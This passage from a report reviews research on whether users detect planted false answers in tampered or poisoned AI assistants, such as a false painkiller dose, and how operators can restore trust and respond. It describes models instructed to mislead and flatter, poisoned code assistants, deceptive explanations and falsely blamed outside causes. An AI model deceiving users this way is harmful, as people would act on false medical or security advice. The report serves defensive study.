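In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Of the 263 who made decisions, 140 had GPT-5 as their adviser and 123 had another participant. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to argue for, as they did with the model. In 48% of conversations, this was not the answer the adviser had originally given. All the decision-makers got feedback, and their adviser's first four answers were either all correct or half correct.

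Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and with a human adviser's 65% of the time. On the final question, 90% of people ended up with the model's answer when its record was perfect, and 55% did when its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results don't necessarily mean that people trust machines more than humans. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Although 94% of those with the model recognised it as an AI, 53% of those with a human adviser thought theirs was an AI too. The quality of the arguments may explain more of the results. The model's messages were about four times as long. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the model. One such statement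 was that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right has little reason to trust the adviser next time. A pharmacist would know the subject, so she might do much better than these advisers.

Human advisers were least successful, at 26%, when they argued for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves. The model persuaded 63% of people when its final answer was false. A model can produce a fluent case for either answer, but Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they believe is false.

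Trust in the model was high from the start. In the first conversation, before the model had any track record, 83% of the people who disagreed with it switched to its answer. That share rose to 90% after four correct answers, but the rise could be due to chance. A comparison that better accounted for how often the advice was true showed a clearer rise, from 74% to 90%. New users of an altered assistant may therefore follow a false answer from the first day.

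### Mistakes and intent to mislead

Even people who knew that the assistant was often wrong couldn't tell why. At the end of the first experiment, students rated two explanations for its errors on a scale of 1 to 7. One was that the assistant had made mistakes, and the other, which was true in every case, was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Students with the always-wrong assistant rated the first explanation 5.7 on average and the second 5.9. The other two groups also rated them about equally.

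A nurse who catches the false painkiller dose may therefore report it to the hospital as a glitch. Her report is good evidence that the answer was wrong, but weak evidence about why.

### How closely this resembles an altered model

Jones and colleagues instructed their assistant to mislead people rather than altering its weights. It tried to win every argument and build rapport, and it succeeded more often when its first message flattered the participant, though the researchers can't tell whether the flattery caused this. A model altered to give a false dose might just state the figure, so in this respect the experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an altered model would be.

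The instructed model also conceded some arguments that an altered model might not have. GPT-5 never admitted that its assigned answer was wrong, but GPT-4.5 sometimes did, most often on a question about how fast a sourdough starter grows, where the false answer was hard to defend. Slocum and colleagues trained models on many documents that supported false claims, and those models often defended the claims when challenged.

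A bigger difference is that the always-wrong assistant was wrong about everything in the first four conversations, while a model with one planted false answer is right about nearly everything else. People who can't tell that an assistant is always wrong are very unlikely to notice when one is wrong about a single medicine.

The setting was also artificial. Each person had only five short conversations, all in one session, and earned nothing extra for being right. The researchers told participants not to look anything up and measured their answers immediately afterwards. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. The older adults in the fourth all got feedback, so nobody has tested whether they would do better without it. A parent with a sick child has more reason to be careful than a student answering a puzzle about a canoe, and can also check the leaflet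 that comes with the medicine.

### An illustrative model of trust without feedback

A simple calculation shows how unnoticed errors can raise trust. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a user begins with a belief equivalent to having seen the model give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so she expects it to be right 80% of the time. She adds each new answer to her count, and treats any answer as right unless she notices that it is wrong:

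expected accuracy = (8 + new answers that seem right) / (10 + all new answers)

The model then gives her four wrong answers in a row.

| Errors she notices | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 8/14 | 57% |
| One, while three pass as correct | 11/14 | 79% |
| None | 12/14 | 86% |

The model behaves the same way in each row, and every answer is wrong. If she notices none of the errors, she ends up trusting it more than she did at the start. If she notices a share d of them, her expectation moves towards 1 − d. She began at 80%, so her trust rises whenever she notices fewer than one error in five.

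A more careful user might leave out answers that she hasn't checked. If she noticed one error and ignored the other three answers, her expectation would be 8/11, or 73%. If she noticed none, it would stay at 80%. She wouldn't gain false confidence, but she still wouldn't learn that the model was bad.

The calculation fits the experiments only roughly. It predicts that trust will rise when nobody notices the errors, but reliance in the second experiment stayed about the same over the five conversations. It also assumes that people act on their beliefs, but the students who rated the always-wrong assistant as less accurate followed it just as often.

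### Why an error on one subject escapes notice

The same calculation shows why a model's overall record is a poor way to detect a planted false answer. Suppose the user asks for the maximum doses of 200 medicines and the model gets only the painkiller's wrong. If she notices the error, she expects the model to be right (8 + 199)/210 ≈ 98.6% of the time. If she doesn't, she expects 208/210 ≈ 99.0%. Noticing the error lowers her estimate by less than half a percentage point, and she will probably trust the next answer about the painkiller either way.

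She could instead keep a separate count for the painkiller. If she started it at the same 8 right and 2 wrong answers, one noticed error would lower her estimate of the model's accuracy to 8/11, or 73%, and six would lower it to 8/16, or 50%. If she started with a much weaker belief, equivalent to 0.8 right and 0.2 wrong answers, one noticed error would lower her estimate to 0.8/2, or 40%. With a weak starting belief about each subject, she would learn much faster, but she would also abandon the model on a subject after one accidental slip. Most users can't keep such counts because they don't know which subjects to separate.

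### When people are free to check

Users outside an experiment can look things up, which ought to reveal many of these errors. *The Decision to Verify* tested this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of these answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot named Venezuela instead of Colombia as the South American country with the greatest diversity of plants after Brazil. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

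People accepted wrong answers even though they could have checked them. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time, and some of these wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never saw a reason to check. If hospital staff behave the same way, the nurses who most trust the assistant will be the least likely to catch a false dose it gives.

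The study used a warm chatbot in half of its conditions and a neutral one in the other half. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Many commercial assistants are already friendly, so someone who plants a false answer in one doesn't have to add the warmth.

People who consulted another AI system tended to get more answers right, while those who used ordinary web search did not. People who think of asking another AI system may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking one helps.

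The questions tested general knowledge, and little was at stake, but people may also check too little on medical questions. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people answering medical questions with an AI system checked less and did worse than people without one.

### When people go looking for problems

Some users test a chatbot before they rely on it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They held 551 conversations with it, about two each, and could flag any problem they found. They mostly asked about subjects related to their everyday use.

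Users often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy after the test than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

The paper was accepted for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The researchers explain in a University of Maryland article about it, *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, that many participants used a few trick questions as their own test and took the absence of a failure as proof of reliability. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts. A professional tone, quick replies and links to sources also reassured them.

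It is reasonable to trust a chatbot slightly more after failing to find a fault, but a short test provides very little evidence about planted false answers. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has altered the model to give false answers to 0.1% of questions. Even if she could recognise every wrong answer, 20 random questions would reveal none of the planted ones 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). After 20 good answers, she should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.8%.

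The participants may have had other reasons to trust the chatbot more. Tolsdorf and colleagues think its usefulness and performance influenced them, and an hour of useful answers might have raised their ratings even if nobody had asked them to look for faults. An operator still shouldn't treat a trial by ordinary staff as a safety test, because the trial could make staff more confident in an altered model.

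### Explanations for false answers

A nurse who doubts a painkiller dose given by a model may ask it to explain the answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether explanations make false answers more convincing. They showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict; the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

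*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, but a simpler reason could be the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move only one point towards the truth, but three points away from it. If people's first ratings were mostly on the right side, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. Comparing people who saw the same wrong verdicts with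 and without an explanation gives better evidence of the explanation's effect.

Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective, and belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with them than with logically sound ones. (One sentence in the 2024 version has "increase", but its heading and the negative figure show a decrease.) The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise faulty logic, but that would help little with a false dose if the explanation is logical and rests on a false fact. If a model's explanation is that the liver can safely process 8 grams of the painkiller a day, so 8 grams is a safe daily dose, the nurse has to know how much the liver can process to spot the error.

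Knowledge of the subject didn't clearly protect people in this study either. Participants who considered themselves well informed about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one when they saw a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it.

The earlier version also tested trivia, and one of its sample items wrongly labels as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black. These recorders are bright orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was correct. The 2025 paper reports results only for the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

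### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

Most experiments on reliance imitate an altered model by scripting its answers or instructing it to mislead. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) came closer to a real case by giving programmers an assistant that ran on a poisoned model and suggested code with security flaws. The researchers asked 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, to each write three short programs, which involved encrypting data, querying a database and looking up an internet address.

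One group of developers had an assistant that wrote code from a plain-language description, as ChatGPT does. Another had a completion tool that suggested how to continue code they had begun to type, and the last group had no assistant. The first group accepted the poisoned suggestions in 70–90% of cases, and 70–100% of their programs had security flaws, depending on the task. With the completion tool, 30–80% of programs had security flaws.

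If the groups were equal, each had only ten people, so these percentages are rough. No group used an unpoisoned assistant, so it is hard to separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using any assistant. Ordinary assistants of the time also produced a lot of insecure code. In a test of GitHub Copilot cited by Oh and colleagues, about 40% of 1,689 generated programs had flaws.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) had already found a similar problem with an unpoisoned assistant. People who used it wrote significantly less secure code than people who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Current assistants write much better code, so the rates of accidental flaws are out of date, but developers' ability to spot deliberately planted flaws may have changed less.

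Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, most of them students, and found that they often trusted the code these tools produced and overlooked the risk of poisoning. Programmers can test a suggestion by running it, which a parent can't safely do with a dose. But running a program mainly shows whether it works, and insecure code usually works. A developer who sees an encryption program scramble and restore a message may count the suggestion as correct, although an attacker could read the message too.

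## Correcting users' trust and responding to a tampered model

Users rarely notice false answers by themselves, so an operator has to help them. Before an incident, the operator can have the model express doubt, warn users to be sceptical, or show them an independent source. After an error is found, the operator can correct the answer, apologise or explain the error. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but almost always on accidental errors. A message that restores trust after an accidental error could lead more people to take a wrong painkiller dose if it is used while the model is still altered.

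### Wording that conveys uncertainty

A model can assign a low probability to an answer and still word it confidently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the user. They gave exam and trivia questions to GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since superseded, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer. Across two experiments, 301 people read the answers and explanations without seeing these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

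In the first experiment, the explanations were in the models' usual style. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, which Yi and colleagues call AUROC. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75–0.78, where 0.5 is guessing, but the participants' estimates scored only about 0.6. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. Steyvers described this to his university, UC Irvine (2025), as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

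In the second experiment, the models began their answers with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its probabilities by keeping only the cases in which the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

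Yet the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects. Across all the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubtful wording therefore mainly helps people who can look the answer up, such as a parent who can check the leaflet.

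All this depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true of a planted false answer. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test altered models, but their other measure, expected calibration error, shows the difficulty. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. If an altered model is 99% confident about all 200 medicines and gets 199 right, there is one group, and the error is

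|0.99 − 0.995| = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

By this measure the model is almost perfectly calibrated, yet it would begin its false painkiller dose with "I am sure". AUC could reveal the problem, but only to someone who already knew which answer was wrong. With a single wrong answer, AUC is the share of right answers given with higher confidence than the wrong one. If only 40 of the 199 right doses had higher confidence than the false dose, AUC would be 40/199 ≈ 0.2, and users who relied on the model's confidence would trust the false dose more than most of the right ones.

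Uncertainty wording could still alert users to an alteration that only partly worked. In the smallest model that Tian and Rizoiu trained, some true capitals were only slightly more probable than the false ones, so an assistant that reported its probabilities would have expressed doubt. The operator should base the wording on those probabilities instead of asking the model how sure it is, which Steyvers and colleagues note tends to be less accurate. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a study in which four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia. A tamperer can also write confident wording into the fine-tuning examples.

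### Telling users to be sceptical

A general warning is easier to provide, and most chatbots already display one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether such a warning improves people's decisions. They had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from what the participants believed was an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task both in a laboratory and online, for a total of four experiments.

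The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before its accuracy returned to 90%. All participants heard that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. Half of them also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

The researchers measured performance by d′ ("d prime"), which shows how well someone distinguishes two categories, separately from any tendency to favour one. Someone with no such tendency gets a share Φ(d′/2) of answers right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both groups had a d′ of about 2.0 (84% right) before the advice got worse. While the advice was bad, d′ fell to 1.4 (76%) in the warned group and 1.3 (74%) in the other group. Both groups then returned to 2.0.

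Over the whole session, the advice improved d′ by 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the unwarned group. Warned participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, while unwarned participants accepted 46% and 86%. If the warning made participants any more careful about wrong advice, it also made them slightly less willing to follow right advice. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed a benefit from the warning, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse.

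The warning came only once, before the task began. A reminder that stays on the screen might work better. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Jessica Bo and others in which a disclaimer shown throughout the interaction reduced overreliance. In another 2024 study, by Metzger and others, a disclaimer shown only beforehand didn't change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers.

Participants were also slow to notice that the advice had become worse. Their trust showed no clear change when its accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, and fell only after further drops. (The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after those further drops, but its results and conclusion report that it fell.) One planted false answer would lower a model's overall accuracy by far less than 15 percentage points.

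Even a warning that worked would make users more cautious about every subject. If it led a nurse to look up one dose in 20 at random, she would still have a 95% chance of missing the false painkiller dose, and nearly all her checks would confirm correct answers. A warning about a named medicine would be much more useful, but it can't be written until someone has found the false answer.

### Showing an independent source

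The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people become more careful when someone outside the model tells them which answers were wrong. An operator could provide this feedback by checking a sample of answers and telling users the results. However, good results on other subjects could make users trust the planted answer more.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) found evidence for this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They showed 300 people a simulated AI's labels for pictures. Half the participants saw animals and half saw shapes. Everyone could judge the label on a cat or a circle, but hardly anyone could judge one on a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape the researchers had invented. Nobody told the participants which labels were right. Participants used the AI's accuracy on the familiar pictures as a guide to the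 unfamiliar ones. When the AI began mislabelling familiar animals, they also agreed with it less about obscure ones.

As Pareek and colleagues point out, that rule works only if accuracy on the two kinds of question is similar. An altered model doesn't meet this condition. A nurse who finds it correct on ten doses she knows will have more confidence in its answer about the painkiller dose, which she doesn't know. An operator that publishes a monthly score of 99.5% on doses would encourage the same mistake.

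Showing the official figure beside each answer avoids this problem. Whenever the hospital's assistant mentions a dose, its software could display the approved maximum from the hospital's list. The nurse would then see the model's 8 grams next to the approved 4 without having to suspect the answer first. The software must copy the figure directly from the list, because if the model retrieves or summarises it, the false dose could appear in both places.

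For the many subjects that have no such list, the operator can have experts check a random sample of answers. This helps the operator far more than any one user. If a pharmacist checks 1% of all dose answers, a parent who asks once has a 99% chance of getting no feedback. But if 3,000 people ask about doses in a month, a tenth of them about the painkiller, the pharmacist's 30 checks have about a 96% chance of including at least one painkiller answer (1 − 0.9³⁰). The parent benefits only if the operator then contacts everyone who received the false dose.

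No experiment described here tested such checks on a model with one planted false answer. Even feedback after every answer may not make people better at judging the next one, since the clinicians in Choudhury's study learned the truth after every case and didn't clearly improve.

### Who should correct the error

Once an operator learns that its chatbot gave a false answer, it has to decide who should correct it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dishes. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. They rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 7 before and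 after the correction, and rated Drew at the end.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Average fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Drew's ratings were about 0.8 points higher when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged. Their design can't establish this, because participants rated Drew's credibility only once, and there was no group in which Drew made no error or nobody corrected it. The results do show that self-correction left Drew with better ratings than the other two methods. (The statistical tests imply that the comparison used 102 of the 120 participants.)

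Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, but not when the correction came from elsewhere. The correlation, in a group of about 33 people, was 0.38, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport so that later corrections work better. One modest correlation is weak support for this advice, and *The Decision to Verify* found that warmth also makes people agree with wrong answers more often.

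Drew could correct itself because the researchers knew the truth and programmed the correction. An altered model with a false dose in its weights can correct itself only if a user or the operator supplies the right figure, and the correction lasts only for that session. One participant took Drew's correction as a sign that it "learns and updates his sources", but it would be wrong to conclude the same from an altered model's apology.

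### Apologies, explanations and promises

In the second part of their experiment, Pareek and colleagues compared messages an AI might give after a run of errors. The simulated AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Just before its accuracy recovered, participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, a notice that the underlying model had been updated, or no message.

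Trust recovered most after the update notice, ending higher than before the errors. The apology came next, followed by the promise and no message, while the denial did worst. The AI was highly accurate in the first and last phases, so trust that ended above its original level may have been too high. More importantly, the AI improved in every group in this experiment, but a company can announce an update without fixing anything.

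Martell and colleagues found no difference between their three repair measures, but they did not include a group that received none. Pareek's experiment included such a group, so it gives better evidence that the message matters.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose among routine, explanatory and empathetic apologies from a chatbot. People generally preferred the apology that explained the error, though they sometimes preferred empathy when the error involved bias. But people may like an apology without relying on the chatbot's next answer.

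OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consulting company's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes two experiments that did measure reliance. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The advice was accurate until one large error. A plain apology from the AI didn't restore reliance. After an error and an apology, the weight participants gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. In the weight-estimation task, reliance recovered better when the AI's apology attributed the error to something external, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received, than when it attributed the error to the AI's own limitations.

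By contrast, participants in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an earlier study of 37 people, rated AI agents as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. The two results may be compatible, because this one concerns how people rate an agent and the other concerns how far they follow its advice. People may admire an agent that accepts blame for a lasting weakness and still, sensibly, give its next estimate less weight.

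The summary also raises the possibility that an AI might sometimes falsely blame an outside cause, for example to keep a navigation system's user calm. This would be dangerous in a tampered medical model, because an invented excuse about missing data would satisfy users and stop them from reporting the pattern of errors that could reveal the tampering.

Explanations can also keep people using a system. TU Dortmund describes an online experiment with 261 people in which a conversational AI agent failed and then tried to repair trust, either in a human-like way or by explaining the failure. Both approaches restored people's stated trust about equally, but more people kept using the agent after an explanation.

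A chatbot's manner may also affect users' trust. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, had 132 students in Shanghai play seven rounds of an investment game with advice from a chatbot that human operators secretly controlled. In each round, students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to entrust to it. The chatbot spoke to about half of them as an equal, calling them "friend", and behaved like a servant to the others, calling them "master". The researchers arranged for the investments to lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

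The students entrusted more coins to the friend-like chatbot, and their investments stayed relatively stable after the losses. Mou and colleagues describe friendship as a buffer against damage to trust. Continuing to invest may have been reasonable, because sound advice can still lead to a loss. If a model had been altered to give false answers, the same buffer would keep people following it after it had already misled them.

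Warmth can also count against a chatbot once users learn it was wrong. After hearing from Dr. Kerry that Drew had been wrong, one of Sen and Lee's participants decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". This was one person's comment, but it suggests how users might react to news of tampering.

### When recovered trust does harm

The main objection to using this research after tampering is that it often treats recovered trust, or continued use, as success. That makes sense if the system has improved, as it had in Pareek's experiment. But if the altered model is still giving a false painkiller dose, an apology that restores users' trust will lead more people to take that dose.

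This example uses invented numbers to weigh the harm of a well-written apology against its benefit. An assistant gets 10,000 questions a month about doses, 1,000 of them about the painkiller. After news of an error, users act on half of its answers. The apology raises this to 85% on every subject. If the operator has replaced the altered model, users act on 3,500 more correct answers. If the operator hasn't, they act on 3,150 more correct answers and 350 more false doses.

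With the altered model, the apology does more good than harm only if taking a false dose is less than nine times as bad as ignoring a correct one (3,150/350 = 9). A user who ignores a correct dose can usually find it in the leaflet within a minute, whereas one who takes a false dose may need hospital treatment. The operator should therefore not try to restore users' trust until it has repaired or replaced the model.

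A better test of a repair message would compare two groups who see the same message after the same error. The model would then be sound for one group but still give the false answer to the other. A useful message would make both groups more likely to use correct answers but no more likely to use the false one. Messages that name the affected subject might pass this test, but a general apology probably wouldn't, because it doesn't help users tell correct answers from the false one.

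### Honest mistakes and tampering

Peter Kim and colleagues distinguished two kinds of broken trust in 2004. A failure of competence is an error or an inability to do something, while a failure of integrity involves dishonesty or other moral wrongdoing. Sen and Lee class factual errors by a chatbot as failures of competence, and argue that the best way to repair trust after them is to show that one can find and fix the problem. According to the literature that Mou and colleagues review, apologies usually help after failures of competence but may backfire after failures of integrity.

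Tampering is hard to classify as a failure of either competence or integrity. The model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The person who planted the false dose does, but users trusted the operator, not that person, whom they may never have heard of. The operator's failure was one of competence if an outsider altered the model and the operator failed to check it, and one of integrity if the operator wrote the false dose into the standing instructions itself or knew about it and said nothing.

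Users usually can't tell a mistake from deliberate deception, as Jones and colleagues found, so they depend on what the operator tells them. An operator that calls tampering a glitch may benefit from the forgiveness people extend to honest mistakes, but if users learn the truth, they will have good reason to think the operator dishonest as well as careless.

The findings on self-correction probably don't carry over to tampering. Many of Sen and Lee's participants forgave Drew because they took the correction as a sign of honesty and the error as a mistake made in good faith. Learning that somebody had planted the error would undermine that interpretation. The finding that blaming an outside cause restores reliance looks more promising, because that explanation would be true after an outside attack. But the cause in that experiment was missing information, and people may react differently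 to an attacker who could strike again.

An operator that deliberately broke users' trust needs to offer something outsiders can verify. Mou and colleagues' review mentions audits and penalties among the measures that can repair trust by deterring future violations. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, but the published versions lacked a line the company later blamed for antisemitic posts. Publishing instructions reassures people only if someone can confirm that they are the ones in use.

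### Responding to a confirmed case

Once an operator has confirmed a planted false answer, it should stop the harm first and try to restore trust last. *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from NIST, supports parts of this sequence. It recommends that organisations be able to deactivate AI systems whose results depart from their intended use, inform affected communities about incidents, and document their recovery. It doesn't specifically address planted false answers, so the details below are based on evidence about how these answers spread and how people respond. Only the correction of false beliefs has direct experimental support for its effect on users. The studies described here didn't test how users respond to the other steps.

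1. Withdraw the altered model, or the altered instructions, documents or memory entries if the falsehood is there. This shouldn't wait until the operator knows who was responsible. Staff should first save the weights, instructions and logs, because a hurried replacement could destroy the evidence. A hospital also needs a substitute, such as its printed dose list, since withdrawing the assistant takes away its correct answers too.

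2. Identify the affected sessions and derivative models. Staff should search the logs for every name of the painkiller, including brand names, and not only for the false figure. They should also list any models that the organisation trained, merged or compressed from the altered one, and any documents that contain its answers. If the logs are incomplete, the operator should treat everyone who used the assistant in that period as possibly affected.

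3. Tell users which answers were false. The notice should name the medicine, give the dates and the false figure, and explain what to do if someone has taken too much. A vague notice that "some answers may have been inaccurate" doesn't tell a parent whether the child is at risk. It may also lower trust in everything the assistant says, since distrust spread from one subject to another in Dhuliawala's experiment. Whether a specific notice would limit this is untested.

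4. Correct the false belief, as well as any leaflets or protocols that repeat it. Sen and Lee's corrections used a "truth sandwich", which puts the true fact before and after the explanation of the falsehood. All three sources worked about equally well, so the operator can choose whichever reaches the most people. In the experiment everybody received the correction, whereas few patients will happen to visit a web page about it. A named pharmacist or manager should take responsibility. *Beyond Bullshit*, a philosophical paper, argues that a chatbot can't apologise in a morally serious sense, because it only produces the kind of words that people use when they do.

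5. Retest the replacement before anyone uses it. It needs the same tests as a newly bought model, and so do any derivative models. If the operator has retrained the altered model instead of replacing it, staff should take particular care over leaflets and prescription checks that depend on the dose. Only after these tests should the operator announce that it has updated the model, because Pareek's results suggest that people will believe the announcement.

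6. Report the case to the model's developer, to the site or supplier that provided the altered copy, and to any regulator that the law requires the operator to inform. The report should include the hash of the altered file, the questions that produced the false answer and the dates of use. Other organisations that run the same file can then check their own copies, and their users may be taking the same dose.
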